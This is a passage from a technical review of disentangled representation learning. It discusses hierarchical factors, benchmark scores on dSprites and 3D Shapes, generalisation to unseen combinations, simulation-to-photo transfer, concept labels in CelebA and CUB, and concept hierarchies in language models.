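The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on the one-chop version of Chopsticks with both slope and intercept. Ross and Doshi-Velez supplied the true tree and the true branch of each item, then added the parts of COFHAE in stages. A flat autoencoder had a low R⁴c. Adding the tree raised it, and so did adding the branch assignments. Adding an ordinary total correlation penalty did not appear to help. Replacing it with the conditional penalty raised the score almost to that of the fully supervised model. The conditional penalty did not achieve this without the branch assignments.

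Results across all nine sets were less clear-cut. The ordinary penalty sometimes helped, but the conditional one tended to help more. The two penalties differ only in which items they shuffle together, so the experiment isolates the harm of assuming that nested factors are independent.

Several causes could explain the weaker results on Spaceshapes. Each branch still has several continuous factors, and the impossibility theorem for independent factors applies to them. Training against a second network is also unstable, and even some fully supervised models failed to converge on this data set. Spaceshapes is also a mild test of hierarchy under R⁴c, because a flat representation with two position latents and one merged latent can capture everything except the length of the jet.

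### Fewer numbers to store

Flat representations also waste space when most items need few numbers. Ross and Doshi-Velez give an example in which seven eighths of the items in a data set vary in one dimension and one eighth vary in eight. Each number takes 32 bits. A flat vector must have room for eight numbers, so every item takes

8 × 32 = 256 bits

A hierarchical representation stores one number or eight, plus one bit to say which:

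(1/8 × 8 × 32) + (7/8 × 1 × 32) + 1 = 32 + 28 + 1 = 61 bits

They suggest that a training objective that minimises description length, including the size of the model, might produce hierarchical representations without explicitly requiring them. They did not test or prove this, and they expect the factors within each branch to remain ambiguous even if the branches are not.

The saving depends heavily on the example. If half the ships in Spaceshapes have jets, one image in six needs four numbers and the rest need three. The average is 3.17, only about a fifth less than the four in a flat vector. An objective based on description length would favor that hierarchy much less strongly.

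### Limits of the method

The method works only with trees, so each group of factors has a single parent. It cannot directly represent a factor that requires two unrelated conditions, such as a reflection that exists only when an object is shiny and a lamp is on. Ross and Doshi-Velez say that their framework could be extended to more general graphs.

All nine data sets are synthetic, and the main experiments add no noise. In preliminary tests with noisy Chopsticks, MIMOSA misclassified some one-dimensional surfaces as two- or three-dimensional, because noise scatters points around a line in several directions. Photographs have far more sources of small variation. The researchers proposed patient data and population genetics as applications but did not test them.

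MIMOSA also has many settings. The most critical is how nearly parallel the directions of two neighbouring points must be before the algorithm joins them. On a scale where 1 means perfectly parallel, the threshold was 0.99 for Chopsticks and 0.95 for Spaceshapes. A user can tune the settings for high coverage without labels, but checking purity or the tree requires outside information, and changes that improve coverage often reduce purity. COFHAE's results also tended to get worse when the factors followed Gaussian distributions, probably because independent Gaussian factors can stay independent when rotated.

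### Later work on hierarchical factors

Researchers have continued to study hierarchies in images, but often use the word in a different sense. Later in 2021, *Boxhead* introduced another synthetic image set and criticized researchers for testing disentanglement almost solely on toy data with independent factors. It gave its factors a hierarchical structure to test how existing methods perform in such settings.

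#### Learning trees from photographs

*Tree Variational Autoencoders* (Manduchi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) applied a learned tree to photographs. Its model, TreeVAE, has a group of latents at each node. To generate an image, it draws the latents at the root, then randomly goes left or right with probabilities that depend on them. It draws the next group given the previous one and continues until it reaches a leaf, whose own decoder produces the image. Each path uses only some of the latents, as in COFHAE. Training starts with a root and two leaves and repeatedly splits the leaf that holds the most images.

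On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tree separated vehicles from animals without labels. With ten leaves, its grouping matched the true classes for 53% of the images, compared with 19% for the best alternative. All the methods compared also learned from altered copies of each photograph, which indicated which kinds of change to ignore. Manduchi and colleagues added these copies because photographs can be grouped in many ways, such as by colour or landscape.

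These results show that a model can find a rough taxonomy in real images, but they do not show disentanglement. In the experiments on photographs, each node had 64 latents, and the scores measured how well the leaves matched the classes and how well the model fitted the data, not whether any latent followed a single factor. A tree also suits some attributes poorly. When a tree with eight leaves was trained on the celebrity photographs of CelebA, the share of smiling faces ranged from 22% to 67% across the leaves. Every leaf therefore contained both smiling and non-smiling faces, and each branch has to represent smiling separately. *TreeDiffusion* (2024) adds a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, to TreeVAE.

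#### When a hierarchy is identifiable

Ross and Doshi-Velez did not prove that unlabelled data determine the hierarchy, but Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove such a result for discrete concepts in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*. In their model, low-level concepts such as the type of a dog's eyes and fur directly affect the image, and higher-level concepts such as its breed explain why certain eyes and fur go together. Under their conditions, unlimited unlabelled images determine the low-level concepts up to order and naming, and the graph above them up to certain equivalent forms. The graph need not be a tree, so several high-level concepts can influence the same lower one.

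The theorem requires every combination of values of the low- and high-level concepts to have a probability greater than zero. A dog's breed can make brown eyes very likely, for example, but it can't rule out blue ones. Strict entailment breaks this condition, because a dog that is not an animal has a probability of zero. The theorem therefore covers hierarchies of strong tendencies but not of logical implication. It also requires the low-level concepts to affect sufficiently different parts of the image. It does not recover continuous attributes such as size and lighting, which Kong and colleagues leave to future work, and this excludes phase and jet length in Spaceshapes.

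On simulated data from nine known graphs, their method scored between 0.93 and 0.98 out of 1 for recovering the structure, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for an earlier method that does not allow for higher-level concepts. They also looked for hierarchies in a diffusion-based image generator. The word "dog" changed the picture only if added to the text prompt at the first step, while "wide eyes" still worked at step five. They therefore interpret "dog" as the higher-level concept, but acknowledge that their theory gives no guarantees for such generators.

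Nesting can help if class labels are available. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that comparing two classes can separate the concepts unique to each class from all the others. Its example is a child learning about barking and meowing by comparing dogs with cats. In Spaceshapes, only moons have a phase, so shape labels provide a similar contrast, which is missing from a full grid such as dSprites.

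#### Concepts and sub-concepts

Other researchers build the hierarchy into the model and supply labels for part of it. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes an image model in which each named concept can have sub-concepts. The model computes the probability of a concept from that of its most likely sub-concept, so strong evidence for a sub-concept also counts as evidence for its parent, as entailment requires. *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the model to sub-concepts of sub-concepts. The extended model discovers these using labels only for the top level. Experts then interpret each discovered concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most strongly.

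*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) draws on a philosophical distinction between simple ideas, such as an apple's colour and taste, and complex ideas built from them, such as the apple itself. It argues that researchers disagree about whether latents should be independent because they overlook this hierarchy. However, the hierarchy relates a whole to its properties, and that relation is neither nesting nor entailment.

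#### Whether researchers adopted the benchmark

Researchers seem to have cited Spaceshapes more often than they have used it. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* explains it and concludes that hierarchical methods do much better than flat ones when the factors form a hierarchy. *Enhancing Visual In-Context Learning by Multi-Faceted Fusion* (2026) mentions factors whose activation depends on a parent's value, but only as related work, and repeats the claim that hierarchical designs work better. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured that advantage on data that exactly matched the tree structure their method assumes.

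The later hierarchical methods described here used other data and scores, partly because they had other aims. The definition of a hierarchy also varies. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which concerns taxonomies inside trained models, allows a concept to have several parents, so its hierarchies would not fit the trees of Spaceshapes.

Disentanglement research still relies mainly on flat factors. *From Core to Detail* calls dSprites and 3D Shapes "standard disentanglement benchmarks". In 2026, *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, the paper behind FactoMap, introduced a synthetic dataset, FactoShapes, because its experiments needed continuous values, simple rendering and control over how often each value occurs. FactoShapes can generate any number of images in which only the chosen factors vary, but it samples each of those factors independently.

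## Do high scores predict success on new combinations and real images?

Recent methods come close to the maximum FactorVAE score on 3D Shapes, but their DCI scores are further from the maximum. The best recent scores on dSprites are lower on both measures. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports the highest recent scores on 3D Shapes. Its method combines latents from different images and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from the result. *From Core to Detail* uses invertible networks. In *Disentanglement in Difference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) move a generator's latent code a short way along one dimension, then along another, and train a second network to push apart the encodings of the two resulting image changes. None of these methods trains on factor labels.

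| Data set | Source (no factor labels in training) | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | *Modular Compositional Bias* | 0.975 | 0.837 |
| 3D Shapes | *From Core to Detail* | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3D Shapes | Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.49 |
| dSprites | *From Core to Detail* | 0.81 | – |
| dSprites | Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.58 |

The table may not include the highest published scores. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports the highest mean DCI on 3D Shapes among the methods it compares, and the highest or joint highest FactorVAE score. Some older results are also higher. In 2022, a β-VAE with the HFS penalty reached a median DCI of 0.91 on 3D Shapes, and in 2021 many models that learned from pairs of images reached 1.

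DCI scores from different papers are also hard to compare. The three papers in the table report scores of 0.61, 0.42 and 0.37 for β-TCVAE on 3D Shapes. They train their models differently and use different predictors to compute the score. Zhang and colleagues use linear classifiers, *From Core to Detail* uses a random forest, and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* uses boosted trees.

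"Without labels" also needs a qualification. Zhang and colleagues tuned each baseline for its disentanglement score on a validation set, and computing that score requires factor labels, although the standard protocol, as *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* describes it, uses labels only for evaluation.

Models score close to the maximum on 3D Shapes under the FactorVAE metric and, with weak supervision, under DCI. Their scores on dSprites are not close to the maximum under either metric, although part of the gap may come from the orientation labels, which no model can uniquely determine from an image of a square.

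### Withholding combinations

If a model has separate latents for shape and position, it seems that it should be able to handle a square in a place where it has only seen hearts. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing images from dSprites and 3D Shapes before training and then asking models to reconstruct them. They used three levels of difficulty:

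- Recombination to element: the training set lacks one small block of combinations. For dSprites, they divided each of the five factors into three bins, which gives 3⁵ = 243 blocks, and removed one that contained small ellipses at the lower right within a certain range of rotations.
- Recombination to range: the training set lacks every image that combines certain values of two factors. For example, it has squares on the left and other shapes everywhere, but no squares on the right. This removes a sixth of dSprites.
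- Extrapolation: the training set lacks part of a factor's range altogether, such as every image with a shape on the right.

They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with several penalty strengths, and kept the most disentangled of three runs for each. All the models, including the entangled ones, reconstructed the missing block. None passed the other two tests, and a higher disentanglement score did not help. When asked for a square on the right, the more disentangled models drew a different shape they had seen there, while the entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct place. On 3D Shapes, the models failed in the same way when the training set lacked oblong objects in half the hues.

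Reconstruction might give a model little reason to learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues also devised a composition task. The model receives two images and an instruction, such as "shape", and must redraw the first image with the shape of the second. This produced much more disentangled latents but the same pattern of failures. The error in the table is the negative log-likelihood of the correct image, so lower is better:

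| Missing from training | Disentanglement | Error on training images | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Part of one factor's range | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

Montero and colleagues conclude that the models succeed when a missing image closely resembles training images, whether or not their latents are disentangled.

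These tests relax different assumptions of the full grid. Removing squares from the right half of the picture makes shape and position dependent in the training data, which also lack some combinations of the two. Squares make up a fifth of the remaining images, and knowing which half the object is in gives 0.17 bits of information about its shape. Removing every shape from the right half leaves a smaller full grid of 368,640 images in which all the factors are still independent. The models failed both tests, so independent factors in the training data do not guarantee that a model can generalize beyond the range it has seen.

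### Failures of the decoder and the encoder

A bad reconstruction could come from an error in the encoder or in the decoder. To test the decoder alone, Montero and colleagues discarded the encoder in their 2021 study and used the true factor values as latents. This representation is perfectly disentangled by construction, but the decoder still failed to generate the combinations missing from the training data.

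The training data don't determine what the decoder should draw when the latents specify a square on the right. A decoder that draws ellipses there fits every training image as well as one that draws squares. A person assumes that moving an object doesn't change its shape, but separate latents don't give the decoder that assumption, so it has to come from the decoder's design or from other data.

This failure was only partly visible in the pixel error. The decoder with the true factors had a lower error on the missing images than the complete models did, although it drew the wrong shapes. If a square covers 400 pixels, replacing it with a circle of the same area in the same place gets only about 72 pixels wrong, while leaving it out gets all 400 wrong. A model can therefore greatly reduce its average error without drawing the right object, so researchers also need to look at the images.

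In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the encoder. They again used the composition task, in which the model is told which factor to change, a form of weak supervision. The models they examined were almost perfectly disentangled on familiar images, typically scoring above 0.95. The training sets left out squares on the right of the image in dSprites, pills (capsules) in half of the hues in 3D Shapes, or cylinders at half of the positions of one arm joint in MPI3D.

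The encoders misplaced combinations that were missing from the training set. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the latents for these combinations shifted towards those of combinations in the training set. The shift was smaller on MPI3D, but the latents there were also more variable than usual. A model can therefore score highly on disentanglement for its training images and still confuse factors in new images.

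Two further tests ruled out the decoder as the only cause. Montero and colleagues first trained encoders to output the true factor values, without a decoder. They also trained a complete model on all the images, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder without the withheld combinations. The encoders failed in both tests. Together, the two papers show that either the encoder or the decoder can fail even when the other is ideal.

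### Factors that affect the same pixels

The models in the 2022 study did succeed on some large gaps in the training data. When the 3D Shapes training set lacked warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls, they reconstructed that combination correctly. They also succeeded on MPI3D when cylinders and spheres never appeared against a salmon background in training.

Montero and colleagues attribute this to whether the factors interact in the image. Floor hue and wall hue affect different pixels, so a model can learn each one separately, without learning how they combine. These two factors therefore come close to the strictest kind of independence that Matthes and colleagues define. Shape and position, however, jointly determine which pixels belong to an object.

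The amount of missing data cannot fully explain the difference. In MPI3D, the successful test removed a sixth of the images that the researchers used, while the unsuccessful one removed only an eighth. (On 3D Shapes, the successful test did remove fewer.)

Changes to the model did not solve the problem. A spatial broadcast decoder, which other researchers had found helpful, handled a circle in an unfamiliar part of the picture when circles were the only shape, but failed a similar test with two shapes. CascadeVAE, whose discrete latents might suit shape better, failed on dSprites. A model built around the mathematics of transformations succeeded with floor and wall hues but not with shape and object hue.

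Interaction between factors may not fully explain the failures either. In Träuble and colleagues' study of correlated factors, a model reconstructed unfamiliar combinations of size and viewing angle, even though both can affect the object's pixels. Shape was not one of the factors in that test, whereas every held-out set of combinations that Montero and colleagues' models failed on involved shape.

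*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports success even on new combinations of object shape and colour in 3D Shapes. Given an unfamiliar pairing, its baseline models usually got the colour right but often drew the shape that had gone with that colour in training. Its own model, which uses linear classifiers during training to separate the two factors, handled new pairings better. The evidence is a random selection of reconstructions, so it shows that the failure can be avoided but not how reliably.

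A score can also rank models correctly even if none of them is good enough to use, as Mahon and colleagues found when they withheld combinations from dSprites and MPI3D.

### Values outside the training range

*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), by Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, tested a wider range of learning approaches, 17 in all. Some of its tests used factor values outside the training range, as in the extrapolation tests above. According to *Lost in Latent Space*, the models had moderate success on some artificial data sets, such as 3D Shapes, but did much worse on more realistic images and in the harder conditions.

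This makes it unlikely that the 2021 failures were peculiar to VAEs. According to *DAVA* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2023), Schott and colleagues concluded that disentanglement improves performance on later tasks but not generalisation beyond the training distribution, although people often expect both.

### From simulation to photographs

The three versions of MPI3D vary the realism of the images while keeping the factors the same. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* uses them to compare photographs of a robot arm with realistic and simplified computer renderings of the same scenes. It covers 270 models, with five settings and three random seeds for each of the six methods of Locatello and colleagues on each version.

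Reconstructions were worst for the photographs and best for the simplified renderings. Models trained and tested on the same version had clearly higher MIG scores than models trained on renderings and tested on photographs. The scores varied too widely between runs to support fine comparisons between methods, but they do show that the encoders transferred poorly.

The three versions differ only in appearance, such as reflections from real surfaces and imperfections of the camera. All three contain every combination of the same seven factors at 64 × 64 pixels, so neither correlated factors nor resolution can explain the unreliable transfer. Even the realistic renderings, which people can hardly tell from photographs, were not close enough to the real images for reliable transfer.

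The choice of method and settings transferred much better than the trained models did. The researchers chose the best model on a simulated version, retrained it on photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The chosen model did better 72% of the time when the selection used realistic renderings and 78% when it used simplified ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the study by Locatello and colleagues, settings transferred between unrelated data sets had a much smaller advantage. Even a crude simulation of the intended scene therefore seems to be a better guide than a generic benchmark.

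Scores also drop from one full-grid data set to another. In *Modular Compositional Bias*, the method with a DCI of 0.837 on 3D Shapes scored 0.458 on MPI3D and 0.365 on Cars3D. Its FactorVAE score fell less, from 0.975 on 3D Shapes to 0.708 on MPI3D and 0.877 on Cars3D. The labelled factors are independent in all three data sets, so these drops reflect more complicated images or less suitable labels, such as the single identity factor in Cars3D. Newer methods have partly closed the gap. On the simplified MPI3D renderings, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* reports a FactorVAE score of 0.931 and a DCI of 0.710, compared with 0.410 and 0.300 for the best VAE in its comparison.

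### Robot scenes with correlated factors

The most favourable evidence on transfer comes from *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), by Dittadi and colleagues. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes the experiment. The data set contains a million high-resolution simulated images of the TriFinger robot, with seven factors, some of which are correlated. More than 1,800 labelled photographs show the real robot.

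Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 models and then trained predictors on the models' representations. They tested these predictors on data unlike the training data, including factor values held out of training and photographs instead of simulated images. More disentangled representations tended to give better predictions on this data.

This appears to contradict Montero and colleagues, but they set a harder task. A predictor only has to recover certain factors from the latents. If each factor has its own latent, an unfamiliar colour may disturb the colour latent and leave the position latent usable. Montero and colleagues required the model to draw the unfamiliar combination, or to encode it correctly in every relevant latent, so a representation that is good enough for the predictor can still fail their test.

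The result is also a correlation across models, so settings that produce disentangled latents may improve transfer for other reasons, such as by making the encoder less sensitive to small details. Even so, the result shows that a disentanglement score can be informative about realistic, high-resolution images whose factors are not fully independent.

### Sequences and real recordings

Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, extended the tests to sequences, in which some factors stay constant and others change over time. They compared six methods on six data sets, including moving versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes, and averaged up to ten scores for each. The best averages were:

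| Data set | Best average score |
|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 |
| Sprites (animated characters) | 0.95 |
| dSprites, static version | 0.83 |
| dSprites, dynamic version | 0.71 |
| dMelodies-WAV (synthetic music) | 0.55 |
| BMS Air Quality (real measurements) | 0.42 |

Barami and colleagues describe 3D Shapes and Sprites as nearing saturation and the other data sets as far from solved. Their new method had the highest score on every data set except the air quality data, where an ordinary VAE did as well.

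The steep decline exaggerates the difference between synthetic and real data because the averages combine different scores. The video averages include tests that swap a factor between two sequences and check the result. Such swaps make little sense for air quality records, where one factor is the month, so the air quality average contains only the three DCI scores. One of these, modularity, was low for most methods across the benchmark. Real measurements also differ from 3D Shapes in noise, in kind of data, and probably in how strongly the factors depend on each other, so the 0.42 cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

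Barami and colleagues trained their best method on VoxCeleb, a collection of real videos of people talking in uncontrolled settings, and tried to change only a speaker's sex. The change was somewhat visible, but the faces were blurry and the background changed too. The researchers blame the VAE-like designs behind all the methods they tested, in which better disentanglement usually means worse reconstruction, and they suggest diffusion models as an alternative. The failure involves at least the decoder, and the blurriness makes it hard to judge which latents are at fault.

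Real videos also lack exact labels, so Barami and colleagues used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to propose and label factors. On 100 examples, its labels matched human labels every time for sex and 92% of the time for background, but only 72% for lighting and 63% for shirt colour. They attribute the lower figures to ambiguity that also affects people. If a third of the shirt colour labels are wrong, even a latent that captures shirt colour perfectly cannot get a perfect score. On Sprites and 3D Shapes, where exact labels exist, the automatic evaluation ranked the methods in almost the same order as an evaluation using those labels.

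### Where disentanglement has helped

Estermann and Wattenhofer list several other benefits reported in earlier studies, including those for abstract visual reasoning and fairness that Locatello and colleagues cite. Disentangled representations also helped a reinforcement learning agent cope with a changed environment without further training. Agents also tended to need less data when their representations ranked higher on an unsupervised measure of disentanglement.

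The evidence on whether disentanglement improves sample efficiency is mixed. The 14,000-model study found no reliable gain when classifiers only had to predict the factors, though separate latents may help more with reasoning about how several factors change from picture to picture. Montero and colleagues accept that disentanglement can improve interpretability and sample efficiency in some tasks, but they dispute the stronger claim that it is enough for handling new combinations.

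Estermann and Wattenhofer introduce PIPE, a measure that needs no labels. They decode one set of images from latents as they occur in the data and another from latents drawn independently of one another, then train a network to tell the two sets apart. If the network's accuracy is a, the score is 2(1 − a), so a network that can only guess gives a score of 1. Higher scores correlated with better performance on abstract reasoning tasks.

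They call this similarity a necessary condition for disentanglement, but their argument assumes independent factors. If the factors are correlated, like height and foot length, the network could tell which pictures were made from separately drawn latents, and a correct representation would lose points. PIPE may therefore be useful on dSprites or 3D Shapes but misleading on photographs of people.

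Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that independence is an unreliable guide to disentanglement, even on dSprites. They tracked a β-VAE, a β-TCVAE and a FactorVAE during training. Total correlation fell in all three, as intended, but MIG fluctuated and sometimes declined. Their alternative does not penalise total correlation, and it had the highest MIG on both data sets, at 0.66 on dSprites and 0.63 on 3D Shapes. However, its generator still draws each latent independently from a uniform distribution. The factors in both data sets are also independent and uniformly distributed, so the results do not show how well the method would work with correlated factors.

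## What do the scores say about hierarchical concepts in the real world?

A high score on 3D Shapes shows that a model can separate shape from colour when the two are unrelated. To conclude that it will also separate concepts such as "dog" and "animal" in photographs, one has to assume four more things:

- The model still separates properties that tend to occur together.
- It still separates them when some combinations are impossible.
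- The properties it separates are the ones that people name and agree on.
- It works on photographs as well as on drawings.

The evidence on the last assumption is mixed, since encoders trained on renderings of a robot arm did poorly on photographs of the same scenes. The other three depend on how real concepts behave, and labelled photographs give some evidence of that.

### Properties that occur together

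CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, calculated the correlations between 39 of these labels. On a full grid, every value in this table would be zero:

| Pair of labels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Heavy makeup and lipstick | 0.80 |
| Lipstick and male | −0.79 |
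| Smiling and high cheekbones | 0.68 |
| Double chin and chubby | 0.53 |
| Young and lipstick | 0.25 |
| Brown hair and bangs | 0.07 |

The strongest of these correlations, 0.802 between makeup and lipstick, is about the same as the 0.8 assumed earlier for height and foot length. It would lower the score of even a perfect representation. If one latent copies the makeup label and another copies the lipstick label, each explains 0.802², or 64%, of the variance in the other label. The R² version of SAP subtracts the second-best latent's R² from the best latent's, so the score for either attribute can be at most 0.36.

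Weaker correlations can leave every combination common. According to counts in *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024), 13,889 of the 29,983 blond people in CelebA (46%) have wavy hair, compared with 29% of everyone else. If the two attributes were independent, about 9,600 people would have both. Even the rarest of the four combinations, blond with wavy hair, has almost 14,000 examples, so the support is complete for this pair. Other labels exclude each other by definition. A goatee is a kind of beard, and *Beyond Identity* (2020) reports that "no beard" correlates negatively with goatees, sideburns and moustaches.

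CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, shows how a taxonomy makes attributes depend on each other. *DiConStruct* (2024) reports that 77% of warblers have a perching-like shape, compared with 45% of other birds, and 73% have an all-purpose bill, compared with 34%. Even if shape and bill were unrelated within each group, they would be correlated in the whole collection because both are more common among warblers.

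Some dependence remains even among attributes chosen to have little in common. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks 112 CUB attributes so that the top ones are informative but overlap little. The thirteenth attribute and each one ranked above it still share, on average, about 7% of the information that a yes-or-no attribute can carry.

### High concept accuracy on real images

Researchers use CUB mainly to test concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the species from them, so a person can check and correct the predicted concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave every species a single list of concepts by majority vote. If most photographs of crows are labelled as having black wings, every photograph of a crow gets that label.

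The usual version has 112 binary concepts, which could form 2¹¹² combinations, or about 5 × 10³³. But each of the 200 species has only one list of concept values, so at most 200 combinations appear. A model can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and looking up its list, without examining any beak or wing.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found signs that models use cues about the species to predict concept labels. The species-level labels agree with the labels of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, so a model that went by what each photograph shows would be limited to roughly that accuracy on the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues attribute much higher accuracies to these cues.

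They also trained classifiers to identify species from the concept labels of individual photographs, without the images. The best was 37.5% accurate, whereas the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is over 70%. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the features of one model to small image patches, the accuracy of species predictions from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Some of the extra accuracy may come from real visual detail that yes-or-no labels omit. But even with small patches, models trained on species-level labels used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail. In another kind of model, hiding the relevant body part barely changed the concept scores.

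High accuracy on real concepts doesn't show that a model separates them, because the model may be using one concept to predict another. It can't do this on a full grid, which contains every combination of factor values, because shape doesn't help predict colour there. This is an advantage of dSprites and 3D Shapes over labelled photographs.

### One branch of WordNet

WordNet is a database of English that links each concept to more general ones. One of its branches includes golden retriever, retriever, dog, canine, carnivore and animal, each a kind of the next. Six unrelated yes-or-no labels would allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but these six allow only seven: none of them, "animal" alone, "animal" and "carnivore", and so on up to all six.

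The hierarchy also affects the FactorVAE score, which relies on holding one factor fixed while the others vary. Suppose a model has a perfect latent for each of the six concepts. The latents with zero variance are those for "dog", "canine", "carnivore" and "animal" in a batch of dogs, and those for "dog", "retriever" and "golden retriever" in a batch without dogs. The score uses the latent that varies least, so it can't single out the one for "dog" in either batch.

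WordNet is also not a tree. It lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", so "dog" has two parents. Ross and Doshi-Velez's method allows only one.

### Where does "orange" begin?

The labels in 3D Shapes don't show where one colour ends and another begins. Its hues appear to be 36 degrees apart on the colour wheel, so it has a red at 0 degrees and an orange at 36 but none of the hues in between, which people would be most likely to disagree about. It also has eight exact sizes but no label for the size at which an object becomes large.

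People have to draw such boundaries themselves when they label photographs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that some CUB crowdworkers might call a species' belly red while others call it rufous, a reddish brown. CUB defines a "large" bird as 16 to 32 inches long, but a photograph may contain nothing to judge length by. CelebA has a label for "attractive", which Park and He treat as a record of the annotators' social judgments rather than a fact about the face.

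*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten data sets used most in research on concept bottleneck models and marks eight of them, including CUB and CelebA, as having subjective concepts.

Disagreement over a category's boundary limits the score of even a perfect latent. Suppose one person calls the three largest sizes in 3D Shapes "large" and another calls the four largest "large", so they disagree about one of the eight sizes. With a suitable threshold, a latent that tracks size exactly can match all of the first person's labels, but the same threshold matches only 87.5% of the second person's. The lower score comes from the disagreement over what "large" means, since the latent still encodes size exactly.

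It is unclear how much of the disagreement in CUB comes from vague boundaries. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the two sets of labels to hidden body parts, variation within species and annotators' errors. When they kept only the labels annotators were most certain of, agreement rose only from 82% to 84%. This suggests that annotators' doubt explains little of the mismatch, but vague boundaries could still contribute, because two people can each be certain about where red ends and still disagree.

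Some concepts also have little effect on the pixels. In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) distinguish the factors that generate an image from concepts, the factors that people perceive. They call a concept "loud" if it changes the image a lot. When position was much louder than the other concepts, a VAE trained on pairs of images learned the other concepts significantly less well. A concept bottleneck model, trained directly on concept labels, was much less affected. A VAE might therefore learn a bird's position long before the shape of its beak, even if the beak is what matters to the user.

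### Independence as the wrong target

In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue that independence is "potentially even harmful" as a target for more complicated data. They point out that real images usually have many more factors than a model has latents, so each factor cannot have its own latent. The factors may also depend on one another, and there may be no definite set of true factors.

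"Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders" proposes a broader aim than disentanglement, called decomposition. First, the encodings of different images should overlap by a suitable amount. With too little overlap, the latents become a lookup table in which similar images need not be close together. With too much, they contain little information about the image. Second, the encodings of the whole data set should match a prior with whatever structure the researcher wants, such as independent latents, clusters or a hierarchy.

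One of their illustrations uses a cross-shaped prior, in which at least one of two latents is always close to zero. This would suit the phase of a moon and the shine of a star in Spaceshapes, which never occur in the same image. A standard Gaussian prior would generate many images with both.

Mathieu and colleagues also show that the β-VAE's penalty mainly controls overlap. With Gaussian distributions and after rescaling the latents, the β-VAE objective equals the ordinary VAE objective plus

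((β − 1)/2) log |S(x)|

and a constant. Here S(x) is the covariance of the encoder's noise for image x, and |S(x)| is its determinant, which grows with the amount of noise. A larger β therefore rewards noisier encodings, but rotating the latents leaves the reward unchanged. This is compatible with the finding of Rolínek and colleagues that β-VAEs do prefer certain axes, because that preference comes from restricting the encoder to separate noise for each latent.

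In the experiments, using a prior that was not the same in every direction improved disentanglement with little or no loss in reconstruction. The experiments also included models with clustered and sparse latents. These results support the claim that the prior matters, but they do not show that a model can learn a taxonomy this way.

Mathieu and colleagues accept that choosing a structure is subjective, but they argue that choosing independence is too. That seems right for photographs, which have no generating program to consult. It also means that a score designed for independent factors cannot fairly compare a model with a hierarchical prior and one with a flat prior.

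### Hierarchies inside language models

Large language models process concepts such as "dog" and "animal", although they are not trained to disentangle anything. They represent each word of a text as a long vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, which is called the linear representation hypothesis.

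#### The geometry of "bird" and "animal"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to taxonomies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They argued that if "animal" has the vector a, then "bird" should have the vector a + b, with b perpendicular to a. Changing "mammal" to "bird" then leaves the amount of "animal" unchanged. They reported this pattern for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

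If a and b have the same length, the vectors for "bird" and "animal" are 45 degrees apart. A test that requires all concepts to have perpendicular directions would count them as entangled, although some overlap makes sense because every bird is an animal. The perpendicular parts are "animal" and "what makes an animal a bird". They resemble the nested latents of Ross and Doshi-Velez, in which the second applies only when the first is present.

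Park, Choe and colleagues also describe sets of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as the corners of a simplex, which generalises a triangle to more dimensions. The simplex is weaker evidence of structure, because almost any four points in a space with thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron, the simplex with four corners. They used lists of words to locate each concept, so their results do not show that a method without labels would find the hierarchy.

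#### Feature absorption

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such concepts without labels. An SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction has its own latent, which fires when the SAE uses that direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number or total strength of firing latents low.

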